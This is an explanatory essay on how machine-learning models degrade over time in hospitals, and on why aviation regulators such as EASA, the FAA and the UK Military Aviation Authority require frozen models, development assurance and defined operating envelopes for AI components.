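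The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. The hospital had about 208 emergency visits a day. If every predicted probability were 3.6 percentage points too low, the ranking would stay the same, but the forecast would be about 7.5 beds short. That shortfall would matter to a manager staffing the wards, though it might not matter to doctors who use the model to decide whom to see first.

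Results were less favourable for sepsis prediction in intensive care, over a longer gap. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, an older retrospective study, applied a model trained on patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89 than it had on patients from 2008–2010.

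Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, examined changes over time separately from differences between hospitals, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Versions trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but those trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. This difference between sites would exist even if no hospital changed over time.

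Their results over time are harder to predict. At one hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests caused shifts, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The researchers detected no shift from the pandemic over the period as a whole, although they did detect one in April 2020. They also detected no shift when two other hospitals replaced a blood test for heart damage with a more sensitive one, although an engineer would probably have worried about that change more than the other two.

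### The finding that 91% of models degrade

The broadest figure comes from simulations outside any certified product. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, combined 32 datasets with four standard types of model, which makes 128 pairs. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. A simulated model trained on one year of data ending at a random date t₀, and the researchers then tested it on data from dT days later. They expressed ageing as a ratio of mean squared errors:

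E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀).

A ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled since training. The researchers kept only models with a good initial fit and datasets without abrupt jumps, so that sudden events wouldn't dominate the results. They found degradation in 91% of the pairs.

Some of the other 9% stayed accurate for years, including on data with strong seasonal changes. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone cannot explain when a model fails. Their results support this conclusion, but the comparison can't show which type of model would last longest on a different task.

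The 91% is a weak guide to the share of deployed models that will degrade. Fifteen of the datasets cover flight delays at US airports, 11 cover share prices, and only six cover hospital waiting times and the weather, so the 128 pairs are far from independent. Share prices are also hard for some of the models to predict. A random forest averages past values, so it can't predict a price above the highest in its training year, and its error will grow in any long rising market. The paper also sets no minimum increase in error that counts as degradation. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. It doesn't estimate this for aircraft equipment either, since flight-delay models aren't installed on aircraft.

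Researchers use public benchmarks to compare training methods on archived data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains data with naturally occurring distribution shifts. *Wild-Time* (2022) focuses on change over time, with seven datasets from different fields and a separate procedure for methods that learn incrementally. These benchmarks can show that a method performs badly under a shift, but the size of the drop depends on which datasets the organisers picked, so it can't be used as a failure rate for deployed products.

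### Medical images and new scanners

In medical imaging, recent field reports describe software failures more often than gradual loss of accuracy. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms, more than 10,000 times a week in total, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong after their release. One algorithm stopped running because someone had changed the description of a type of scan and the routing software no longer recognised the images. Another, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often crashed on images from new CT scanners. These images were larger and had thinner slices than the ones the developers had worked with. When the algorithm crashed, specialists had to draw the outlines themselves, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44.

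These are changes over time at a single institution, and new equipment caused one of them. But a crash is much easier to notice than a slightly wrong outline, and Cook and colleagues report no accuracy figures over time. The clinic's experience therefore doesn't show whether the algorithms that kept running stayed as accurate as they were at release.

Other imaging studies compare performance between settings. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* pooled 45 studies of software that detects bleeding in the skull and found sensitivity 7.0–8.1% lower in clinical implementation than on benchmarks. This is a transfer gap, which a hospital would face on installation day even with new software.

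A badly assembled test set can also create the appearance of drift. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three AI systems on cancer cases from 2008–2010 and healthy controls from 2017–2019, and the measured AUROC of all three rose significantly. When the years were reversed, the same systems' AUROC fell significantly. A hospital that collects its confirmed cancers and its normal scans from different years could therefore report a decline that never happened, or miss a real one.

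### Whether retraining helps

In the Perth simulation, Williams and colleagues retrained the model on all earlier data, either every quarter or every half-year. The average bed error fell from 7.4 to 4.5 with quarterly retraining and to 4.0 with half-yearly retraining, and the difference between the two schedules could be due to chance. Twice as many updates brought no measurable benefit, which matters for a product that needs approval for each new version. Retraining did not improve sensitivity, and the bed error still grew over the six years, though more slowly.

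A simulation with children's emergency visits found a smaller benefit. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared weekly retraining with none, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Weekly retraining reduced the score from 0.123 to 0.113, where lower is better. Most hospitals would probably want a larger gain before taking on 52 new models a year. Subasri and colleagues report that updates triggered by detected shifts significantly improved their mortality model during the pandemic, when one would expect retraining to help most.

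Training on only the latest data can make a model degrade faster. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) trained clinical models at one US health system, Mass General Brigham, and tested them at another, Duke. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of the change of site, it compared each older model with a "newborn" one, also trained at Mass General Brigham, but on data from the same year as the Duke test. A model trained only on a single recent year lost 11.5% of its performance within two years, more than any alternative, while the paper's proposed method lost 2.64%.

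A model that degrades slowly can still perform poorly. In the same comparison, Maximin, a very cautious training method, declined the least, losing only 1.77% over eight years, but it had the lowest worst-case AUROC, 0.731. Its caution had weakened the useful signals along with the unstable ones.

Recent data alone work badly, probably for two reasons. First, a short period can miss part of a cycle. When Vela and colleagues cut the weather data used to train a neural network from a year to three months, its errors became more strongly seasonal and reached higher peaks. Second, recent records may reflect the model's own influence, as with the patients whom an alarm saved. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research on such feedback loops in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data. But Williams and colleagues point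 out that a large recent change can remain a small part of a long history, which may be why their bed error kept growing.

Most of this evidence comes from replaying old records. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, reports that the evidence for automated retraining is largely retrospective, simulated or synthetic, with little from live use. In a replay, the correct outcomes are already available at each update, but a working hospital has to wait for them and pay people to check them, so the benefits in practice may well be smaller.

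### The missing record from aircraft, trains and reactors

Nearly all the long-term evidence concerns hospitals. There seems to be no public study of how the error rate of a machine-learning component in a certified aircraft, train or nuclear plant changed over years of service. This is probably partly because few such components exist. European aviation authorities were still consulting on the rules for them in 2026. Public long-term measurements of a fixed perception model in road vehicles also seem scarce. Vela and colleagues mention an earlier report that models for predictive maintenance had degraded, but give no rates.

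Without such records, nobody can say whether certified systems drift faster or slower than hospital models. The hospital figures are a poor substitute because the causes of drift differ. Admission rates and test-ordering habits drove much of the change in medicine, and a runway detector has no equivalent of either. Its images change for other reasons, such as haze on the lens or repainted runways.

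A lack of reported failures is evidence of stability only if someone also publishes how often the system ran and how carefully people checked its outputs. Safety-critical errors are rare enough that even good records would take a long time to show drift. Suppose a detector's miss rate doubled from 1 in 10,000 landing approaches to 2 in 10,000. Investigators would need about 235,000 independent approaches from before the change, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to know the correct answer for every approach. A fleet of small private aircraft could take years to fly that many.

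## Why certification practice fixes the artefact

Authorities want a model's parameters to stay fixed after approval mainly because engineers cannot repeat the work of proving its reliability every time someone adjusts it. For a very reliable runway detector, detecting a doubled miss rate would take hundreds of thousands of landing approaches, and proving that the detector is reliable enough to certify can take far more.

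### Frozen, deterministic, locked and correct

A frozen model's parameters do not change in operation, but the model can still be nondeterministic, giving different outputs for the same input. Some networks draw random numbers while they compute, for example to estimate the uncertainty of their outputs, and can give different answers for the same picture. Even without random numbers, a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding then makes the totals differ slightly.

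A model that learns in operation can be deterministic in a wider sense if the same starting parameters and the same sequence of images always produce the same result. A pilot could still get different answers for identical pictures on Monday and Friday, because the model would have learned in between.

People in the industry often confuse whether a model's training is deterministic with whether the finished model is. A speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* says of systems trained offline, "Once deployed, they're deterministic." But *WG-114*, a page from the European aviation equipment standards group EUROCAE, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Both can be right if the speaker means the finished model and the standards group means its training. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two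 runs on the same data produce different networks, but each network can be a fixed calculation once training ends.

"Locked" is mostly a medical term. US regulators have used it for an algorithm that doesn't change with use and gives the same result each time for the same input, so a locked model is both frozen and deterministic.

A frozen, deterministic model can still be wrong. If a runway detector of this kind misses the runway in a particular picture, it will miss it every time it receives that picture, so an accident investigator can reproduce the failure.

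Some parts of the system can still change after its parameters are frozen. EASA's landing aid smooths its results over successive frames, so the displayed position depends on earlier pictures as well as the current one. This is ordinary memory that engineers specified in advance.

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a model "learned" if it is static in operation and "learning" if it continues to change. The agency avoids "offline" and "online" because readers might think they refer to an Internet connection. In the agency's view, safety depends on whether the algorithm stays under the designer's direct control.

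### The argument in steps

Authorities rarely spell out the whole argument for freezing, but their guidance relies on most of its steps. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evidence about how a model performs belongs to the version that engineers tested.
2. The evidence holds only for the conditions that the tests represent.
3. After a change to the model, the old evidence no longer counts unless engineers can put a limit on what the change did.
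4. In a neural network, a small change to the parameters can alter the output for any input, so engineers can seldom set a useful limit.
5. Therefore each new version needs its own safety assurance before it enters service.

The FAA defines safety assurance as all the work and documentation that together justify accepting the risk. A model that learned in flight would produce new versions faster than anyone could do this work, and the agency concludes that nobody can qualify each one.

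### How little a perfect test record proves

The premise that evidence belongs to one version would matter less if evidence were cheap. A short calculation shows why it isn't. Suppose that every trial of a system fails with the same unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 99% upper bound on p is the value at which such a perfect record would have only a 1% chance of occurring:

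(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01, so p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n) ≈ ln(100)/n ≈ 4.6/n.

The number of failure-free trials therefore grows in proportion to the reliability that engineers want to show:

| Failure rate to show, at 99% confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 460,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 46 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The usual target for catastrophic failures on large aircraft is one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 99% confidence through flight testing alone would take about 4.6 billion hours without a failure. That is about 525,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or about 153 years for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. A single failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 6.6 billion hours.

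Assuming that test images are independent is also generous. Bougacha and colleagues tested their runway detector on 53,610 appearances of runways at unfamiliar airports. It missed some, but if it had found them all and the images had been independent, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been about 1 in 11,600. The images came from only about 130 airports, though, and odd markings at one airport would affect every picture of it. If failures occur airport by airport, the effective sample size is closer to 130, and a perfect record would only show that the detector fails at fewer than about 3.5% of airports.

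Replacing the model resets the count of trials. If 1,000 aircraft each make 200 approaches a year with the landing aid, a year without failures gives 200,000 trials and an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 43,000. If the company releases a new model every month and the evidence doesn't carry over, each version gets about 16,700 trials, and its bound is 12 times as high.

If twelve successive versions from the same engineers had worked well, most people would rightly trust the thirteenth more than a newcomer's first attempt. That trust would rest on how the engineers work, because nobody has flown the thirteenth version. Authorities do accept evidence about how developers work, and they depend on it for conventional software.

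### Evidence about how engineers built the software

The UK's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, states in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) that it is infeasible to test an AI component in all foreseeable operating conditions, and that such testing is no substitute for development assurance. It adds that the same is true of complex conventional software.

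For software on civil aircraft, development assurance mostly means following DO-178C, a standard from 2011. Engineers start with what the aircraft needs, derive requirements for the software, break those into more detailed requirements, and write code to meet them. They record the links between levels so that a reviewer can trace between any line of code and the need it serves. They then test the code against each requirement. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers also examine abnormal conditions such as equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

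A conventional runway finder might be required to locate each corner within two pixels. A more detailed requirement could be to treat a pixel as paint if it is at least 30% brighter than its surroundings, and one line of code would make that comparison. A reviewer who doubts the 30% threshold can look up the reason for it. If the threshold is wrong for wet concrete, engineers know which line to change and which requirement to correct.

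The case for this evidence is that a disciplined process removes many mistakes, and that aircraft built this way have an excellent record. The FAA credits that record to assigned responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and the management of risks in service. Nobody has a formula that converts compliance with DO-178C into a failure rate, such as one per billion hours.

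Engineers can verify that the aircraft's computer calculates a neural network faithfully, but they cannot trace the network's parameters to what the aircraft needs. If one parameter in a runway detector were 0.0137, no engineer could document why it isn't 0.0138. The FAA points out that the designer cannot derive detailed requirements for a learned algorithm from the higher-level ones, because the learned algorithm takes the place of the detailed requirements.

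The usual check that tests have run all the code is also nearly useless for a neural network. In conventional software, code for handling snow runs only when there is snow, so code that never ran during testing points to an untested situation. A neural network applies the same multiplications and additions to every image, so one summer image can run almost all of its code without showing how the network handles snow.

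Engineers also normally list how each part could fail and the effects of each failure. The FAA doubts that they can do this fully for a learned algorithm, because its abnormal behaviour may be impossible to identify in advance. As a partial remedy, it suggests extensive stress tests on the component, followed by more tests once it is integrated into the system and the aircraft.

EASA proposes to replace the missing links with what it calls learning assurance. This consists of planned, systematic actions to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the result meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust. The evidence covers whether the data are correct and representative, how training went and how engineers verified the trained model. EASA accepts that some uncertainty may remain, and asks for separate measures to reduce the risk.

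This evidence applies to a particular version of the detector, because it describes specific datasets, one training run and the checks that followed. If the detector kept learning in flight, it would train on each day's images, which nobody would have checked and often nobody would have labelled.

### Small changes with wide effects

Engineers can change conventional software after certification without repeating the whole certification, because they can limit which parts of the software the change affects. If a programmer alters how the landing aid draws its display, for example, the engineers can show that the runway finder never uses the altered code, and retest the display.

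Changing a neural network's parameters is different, because most parameters contribute to the output for most images. Write g(x; w) for the output on image x with parameters w. For a small change Δw,

g(x; w + Δw) − g(x; w) ≈ Σ (∂g/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ.

The derivatives depend on x, so a change that hardly matters for one picture may matter a great deal for another. Testing a sample of pictures shows the effect on those pictures, but a guarantee would have to cover all the others as well.

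Engineers can sometimes derive a mathematical limit on the effect of a change, but it is usually too loose to help. Suppose the altered layer is followed by 20 more, and each can at most double a difference it receives. A difference of one millionth could then grow by a factor of 2²⁰, slightly more than a million, to about 1 at the output. The real effect would probably be far smaller, but the engineers would have no proof. Many small changes are harmless, so the claim that small changes can alter behaviour anywhere is best read as a claim about what engineers can prove.

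Retraining can also do harm while improving the average. The earlier detector misses 1% of runways in high sun and 10% in low sun. If engineers retrain it on winter images, it might then miss 1.5% in high sun and 4% in low sun. In winter, when 40% of approaches are in low sun, the overall miss rate would fall from 4.6% to 2.5%, so an engineer who tested the update only in January would approve it. But when low sun drops to 5% of approaches, the new version would miss 1.63% of runways, compared with 1.45% for the old one.

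Two versions of a model with the same overall miss rate can miss different pictures. If each misses 2% of pictures and they never miss the same one, their results differ on 4%. This matters to pilots, who learn where their equipment is unreliable. The FAA wants pilots to have a solid understanding of how automation works and malfunctions, and that understanding would go out of date if the model kept changing.

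There are exceptions. If engineers lower the score at which an alarm sounds from 0.5 to 0.4, the new version can add alarms but cannot remove any, whatever the input. Aircraft also receive new navigation databases every 28 days without anyone recertifying the equipment that reads them. Those databases have a defined format and meaning, so people can check each entry against a published source, and engineers have already shown how the software handles valid entries. A network's parameters are also stored as data, but no published source gives their correct values.

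So the argument applies fully to retraining and much less to changes whose effect engineers can calculate. The FAA seems to allow for this difference, since it asks for "sufficient and proportional" ways to assure a revision.

### What the authorities accept today

The FAA wants different assurance methods for learned and learning models. A learned model goes through assurance during design, and the FAA's existing programme for the safety of aircraft in service then covers it. The designer may train an update on data recorded in flight, but the update needs its own assurance, which limits how often new versions can appear. For a learning model, assurance would have to take place in operation or form part of the learning. The FAA treats this as a research topic. It warns that such a model could learn something inaccurate and become less safe, and says new regulations may be necessary.

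Responsibility is another reason for the distinction. The FAA holds the designer responsible for how a system performs and insists that an AI system is not accountable for anything. This rule is easier to apply when the designer has determined exactly what system is flying.

The Military Aviation Authority recommends that early machine-learning components for aircraft stay fixed once trained, and that engineers use them only within defined conditions. It also advises making the system less dependent on them, for instance by adding conventional software that limits what the whole system can do. It does not prohibit adaptive systems. For uncrewed aircraft that need no certificate, it says that an adaptive safety function would probably leave a gap in the evidence, and that developers may have to compensate with manual overrides, "kill" switches or restrictions on use.

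EASA limits the second issue of its concept paper (2024) to models trained offline and frozen at approval. It also limits how critical they may be. With supervised learning, it will initially not accept AI components containing items at development assurance levels A or B, the two highest. With unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels, it will initially accept only level D. EASA's reasons are that experience is limited and that nobody has yet settled how to meet some of the harder objectives. For unsupervised learning, one of those objectives concerns mathematical bounds on performance with new data, which have rarely produced useful numbers for neural networks.

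Engineers can often give a component a lower assurance level if an independent component guards against its failure, but EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside an AI component.

These limits would exclude some functions that look modest. The landing aid could contribute to "hazardous" failures, which correspond to level B on large airliners. The required levels can be lower for small private aircraft, so the same aid might be acceptable in one of those but not in an airliner.

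EASA's proposed specifications of November 2025 (NPA 2025-07) seem to keep the requirement for frozen models. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from a blog on drone rules, the proposal excludes online learning and any system that could fail catastrophically. If that account is accurate, the proposal may allow more critical systems than the concept paper, which also ruled out level B. However, a blog is weak evidence for the exact limit, which could still change. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

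In June 2026, EASA released the proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built from explicit rules and knowledge) and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA left open in its announcement whether the limits on learning in operation and on assurance levels would stay. Adding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) does not mean that EASA will lift the limit on learning in operation, because a developer can do all of that training in a simulator and freeze the result before approval.

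The industry standard that is meant to support these rules is late. A joint committee of EUROCAE and its US counterpart, SAE International, has existed since 2019. Its main document is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. Slides from the same period, SAE International and EUROCAE's *Development and Assurance guidelines for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. As of October 2026 the standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE now aims to publish it by 31 December. It plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

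The draft's title has changed as well. In the consultation it was a "process standard" for products that use AI, and EUROCAE now lists it as "considerations" for equipment that uses machine learning. The new wording sounds narrower and less binding, though a title is weak evidence of what a standard requires.

Until the standard appears, authorities can agree terms for individual projects. The FAA does this through issue papers. In Europe, a special condition can add requirements where the ordinary rules don't fit a new technology. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* contains a special condition that began with a proposal to EASA to embed a trained neural network in a product under certification.

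### Conditions change even when the model does not

One objection to freezing a model is that its certificate can stay valid while operating conditions move away from those in the tests. The FAA says aviation already deals with this problem. As part of the initial assurance, a developer has to consider the conditions a learned model will meet throughout the product's life. If conditions later move outside that range, the FAA will handle the problem as it would for any traditional system.

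Conventional systems do age in this way. Radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground, have worked reliably for decades. In 2021 the FAA began to restrict some low-visibility landings in the United States because new 5G transmitters on nearby frequencies could interfere with altimeters designed before those transmitters existed. The altimeters hadn't changed. The FAA limited their use while the industry worked on filters and replacements, rather than expecting altimeters to adjust themselves in flight.

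The comparison supports freezing, but it also shows that learned models are harder to look after in one respect. Engineers knew which frequencies an altimeter was supposed to reject, so they could anticipate that a strong signal nearby might cause problems. They have no comparable list of what a runway detector should ignore. In the LARD 2.0 experiments, a change in how a simulator rendered the scene ruined a detector's results, and engineers could not have predicted this from the task alone. The FAA's plan to treat both kinds of system alike therefore depends on someone noticing the relevant change, which is much less likely with a learned model.

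Learning in operation wouldn't remove this difficulty, because a learning model also needs some sign that its answers have become wrong. Freezing at least makes the cause of new errors easier to find. If a frozen detector starts to miss more runways, its parameters haven't changed, so engineers can look for the cause in the light, the camera and the airports. The US veterans' risk score kept its original coefficients, so its extra false positives had to come from changes in the patients or their records. If the score had been updating itself, the researchers would have had to separate the effects of those changes from the effects of its updates.

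### Staleness against the risk of change

Freezing a model is also risky, because without updates it may become steadily worse. An authority that considers only the risk that an update may introduce a fault will freeze models for too long.

A simple model shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose that a frozen model's error grows by r percentage points a year, that each update returns it to its original level, and that updates arrive every T years. The average extra error from staleness is rT/2. Suppose also that each update brings an expected harm c, in percentage points multiplied by the years they last. The average total is then

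rT/2 + c/T,

which is lowest at T = √(2c/r).

In an illustrative case, the error grows by 0.5 points a year, and each update has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that adds 4 points for the three months before someone finds it. Then c is 0.05 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the best interval is about five months. Monthly updates would add an average of 0.62 points to the error, yearly updates 0.30 and five-yearly updates 1.26. If the error grew only a tenth as fast, the best interval would be about 17 months.

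These inputs are invented, and the formula leaves out the cost of assurance, which would lengthen the interval. The calculation still shows that wanting fewer errors doesn't by itself justify either constant updating or permanent freezing. The best interval depends on how fast the model degrades and how often faulty updates get through, and there are almost no public figures on either for aircraft. The hospital evidence suggests that degradation can be slow or irregular.

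The formula also counts a point of error as equally bad whether it comes from drift or from a faulty update, which may understate the case for freezing. A faulty update can reach every aircraft in a fleet within days, whereas haze builds up on one lens at a time. But some drift is just as sudden and widespread, as hospitals found when COVID-19 spread in early 2020. A developer who needs a year of assurance before releasing a new version could do little in that situation except switch the model off.

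### Approval as a snapshot

A more basic objection is to certifying versions at all. An approval records what an authority concluded on one date, but a system that meets new conditions every year might need something closer to a licence with regular examinations. On this view, the four premises describe the habits of an industry whose products changed slowly, and regulators should adapt their methods to learning systems rather than make every system fit the existing methods.

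Aviation approval has always involved more than a one-time assessment. The FAA continues to evaluate products in service after certifying them, and it can restrict a design it has already approved. For learning systems, it mentions active performance monitoring and recurrent certification as possible new rules.

Periodic examinations would not be enough for a model that changes between them, though. If a detector passes in January and learns something false in February, the January result does not show that it is safe in March. An authority would need evidence about the learning process, showing that no sequence of flights could push the model outside safe limits. The premises allow for this, since the old evidence stays valid after a change if engineers can limit the change's effect. They rule out unassured change, which includes learning in operation only while such limits are missing.

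The practical disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly engineers can assure a new version. If it took a day, they could replace frozen models often enough to follow most changes, and learning in operation would add little. If it takes a year, freezing will leave some models out of date for long periods. The Military Aviation Authority treats its own caution as temporary, expecting adaptive systems to have serious trouble with certification "until the Assurance of such technologies is better understood".

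## Operating envelopes and what they leave out

A frozen model's test results apply only to the conditions that the tests represent, so engineers have to write down the conditions under which people may use the system. This statement is called an operating envelope. For the landing aid, "daylight, clear weather and hard-surface runways" is a start, but a test engineer also needs to know how high the sun must be and how far the pilot must be able to see.

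### Operational domain and operational design domain

EASA asks for an envelope at two levels. The operational domain (OD) is the set of operating conditions in which the whole AI-based system should work as intended. The operational design domain (ODD) is a more detailed set of conditions for the component that contains the model. Aviation engineers have always recorded operating conditions, but EASA considers their usual records too informal for AI-based systems and too coarse for choosing training data.

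For the landing aid, the OD covers parameters such as altitude, glide slope and weather. The ODD adds image brightness and contrast, which depend on the camera. These two parameters would be of little use in a flight manual, because a pilot can't judge whether contrast is too low for a neural network, but the engineers who select training images need them.

The ranges can also differ between the levels. Suppose the OD allows visibility down to 5 km, but the detector meets its requirements only above 8 km. The ODD can then stop at 8 km, and the rest of the system must handle visibility between 5 and 8 km, perhaps by showing the pilot no guidance. In exceptional cases the ODD can be wider than the OD. For example, engineers might train the detector on steeper approaches than anyone will fly if that improves its results near the limit.

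EASA adapted its definition of the ODD from SAE J3016, a standard that defines levels of driving automation. For road vehicles, the ODD describes the operating conditions of the entire driving system, which is closer to what aviation calls the OD. ISO 34503, a road-vehicle standard from 2023, divides these conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. A car maker's ODD may therefore specify motorways in dry weather but not the contrast of a camera image.

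European aviation guidance has no comparable format. Werner and Christensen (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, note that developers must define both domains with no further guidance on how, and propose a tabular language for doing so. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, had based such a language on ISO 34503, so aviation may adopt the road format as well as the term.

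### An envelope for the runway detector

A small envelope for the runway detector could have five parameters. The distance range below is the one Bougacha and colleagues used for LARD 2.0, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

| Parameter | Permitted range | Divisions for checking the data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway threshold | 280 to 6,000 m | 6: up to 1 km, then one per kilometre |
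| Glide angle | 2.5° to 4° | 3 |
| Sun elevation | 0° to 90° | 4, the lowest ending at 15° |
| Visibility | at least 5 km | 3: 5–7 km, 7–10 km, over 10 km |
| Runway type | asphalt or concrete, standard markings | 2 |

The table omits altitude because distance and glide angle determine it. At 3°, an aircraft 6,000 m from the threshold is about 314 m above it. If engineers listed altitude separately, its range would run from about 12 m to 420 m. The envelope would then include an aircraft 400 m up and only 280 m from the runway, which would have to descend at 55°. EASA therefore wants engineers to record dependencies, where the range of one parameter depends on the value of another. The table needs at least one, since a pilot who can see 5 km can't see a runway 6 km away. A sensible rule might require visibility to be at least one and a half times the distance.

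Some parameters, such as weather, season and the layout of the airspace, may need to be defined in words rather than numbers, which makes them harder to check. EASA suggests that experts in both the model and the surrounding system review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

Engineers then collect data to cover the envelope. Under EASA's guidance, they can verify coverage by dividing the space of conditions into hypercubes, boxes with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each. The table gives 6 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 432 boxes. The visibility rule, which requires at least 7.5 km of visibility when the aircraft is more than 5 km out, removes 24 of them and leaves 408.

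If the 110,000 images in LARD 2.0 were spread evenly, each box would hold about 270. In practice, every box with reduced visibility would be empty, because all the images assume optimal weather. Adding brightness and contrast, with four divisions each, would raise the number of boxes to 6,528 and leave an average of about 17 images in each.

### The steps in the W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and code going down one side and tests going up the other. EASA's learning assurance turns the V into a W, because engineers verify a model before and after converting it for the aircraft's computer.

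Work on the envelope runs through most of the W:

- Before it starts, engineers set the OD as part of describing how pilots will use the system.
- In the requirements stage, they define the ODD and have experts review it.
- In data management, they collect and label images to fit the ODD, divide them into training, validation and test sets, and check coverage.
- In verification, they test the trained model across the whole ODD, including rare cases, and also on some inputs from outside it.
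- Near the end, they confirm that the ODD was appropriate. For the landing aid, the model's own behaviour served as evidence.

Engineers usually repeat parts of this process several times. EASA expects the ODD to change as they do, and suggests that the revisions could stop once the component meets its performance requirements. If the detector keeps failing in haze, for example, engineers can collect more hazy images or raise the minimum visibility. Raising the minimum is legitimate, but it makes the envelope partly a record of where the model happened to work. Changing the data or the training after seeing the test results may also invalidate the test set, in which case the engineers need a new one. The revisions end at approval, because the guidance excludes online learning.

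### Complete data and representative data

Roughly, a dataset is complete if it has enough examples from every part of the ODD, and representative if it has them in the proportions that occur in operation. EASA asks for both, and they can conflict. If 5% of approaches are in low sun, a representative set of 10,000 images has 500 low-sun images. A quarter of the 408 boxes are for low sun, so each of those would get about five images. A set that filled all the boxes evenly would have 2,500 low-sun images, but its unweighted average error would be misleading about real flights.

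Engineers can get around this by filling the boxes evenly, measuring the error in each, and weighting the results by how often each condition is expected to occur. This requires knowing the frequencies, and EASA names the lack of reliable information about them as one of the major difficulties in judging completeness.

MLEAP, an EU-funded research project on the approval of machine learning, looked for methods for assessing whether a dataset is complete. According to EASA, the project found that engineers have to do this case by case with several methods, and that in most cases it takes extensive expert work and judgement. One tool in the project's 2023 interim report is principal component analysis, which compresses the data into two or three dimensions so that people can look for clusters and empty patches in a plot. Another uses entropy, a measure of how varied the data are, to find regions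 so complex that the dataset probably has too few examples of them. A third measures how similar the training and test sets are.

Someone using these tools still has to decide what counts as a gap. An empty area in a plot may mean that nobody collected those images, or that the combination never occurs, such as an aircraft 400 m up when it is 280 m from the runway.

For simple parameters such as altitude, time of day or image brightness, EASA also mentions standard statistical tests that compare the data's distribution with the expected one. But testing one parameter at a time can overlook missing combinations. If 10% of real approaches are steep and 10% are in low sun, a dataset can match both figures without containing any steep approaches in low sun. EASA's own concern is that such parameters may be too shallow for images, because nobody can codify every possible background.

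A more ambitious check is a separate function that takes a whole dataset and returns the probability that the data come from the intended distribution. The function needs no labels, but its developers have to supply examples of unsuitable data, so the result depends on what they thought to include.

### Deriving the envelope from recorded data

Experts may not know all the limits and dependencies of a complicated environment. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive an ODD from records of past operation instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the operating parameters. The method places a bell-shaped function αᵢ on each point, equal to 1 at the point and falling towards 0 with distance. Isolated points get narrower bells, so a stray record doesn't open up a large region. The bells then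 combine into one score for any condition x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two nearby records give 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give almost nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using held-out records, so that no more than a chosen share of future valid records should fall outside. They can also supply conditions they know are unacceptable, and the method then shrinks the nearest bells until those conditions score close to zero.

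Christensen and colleagues tried this on two research versions of an aircraft collision avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres (622,110 recorded states) and one for horizontal manoeuvres (385,925). The true envelopes were known, so they could check the results on a million test points for each. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the envelope, compared with 79% and 74% if it had accepted every point. But the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either envelope, and with the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid records, the method accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical envelope and 46% of those inside the horizontal one.

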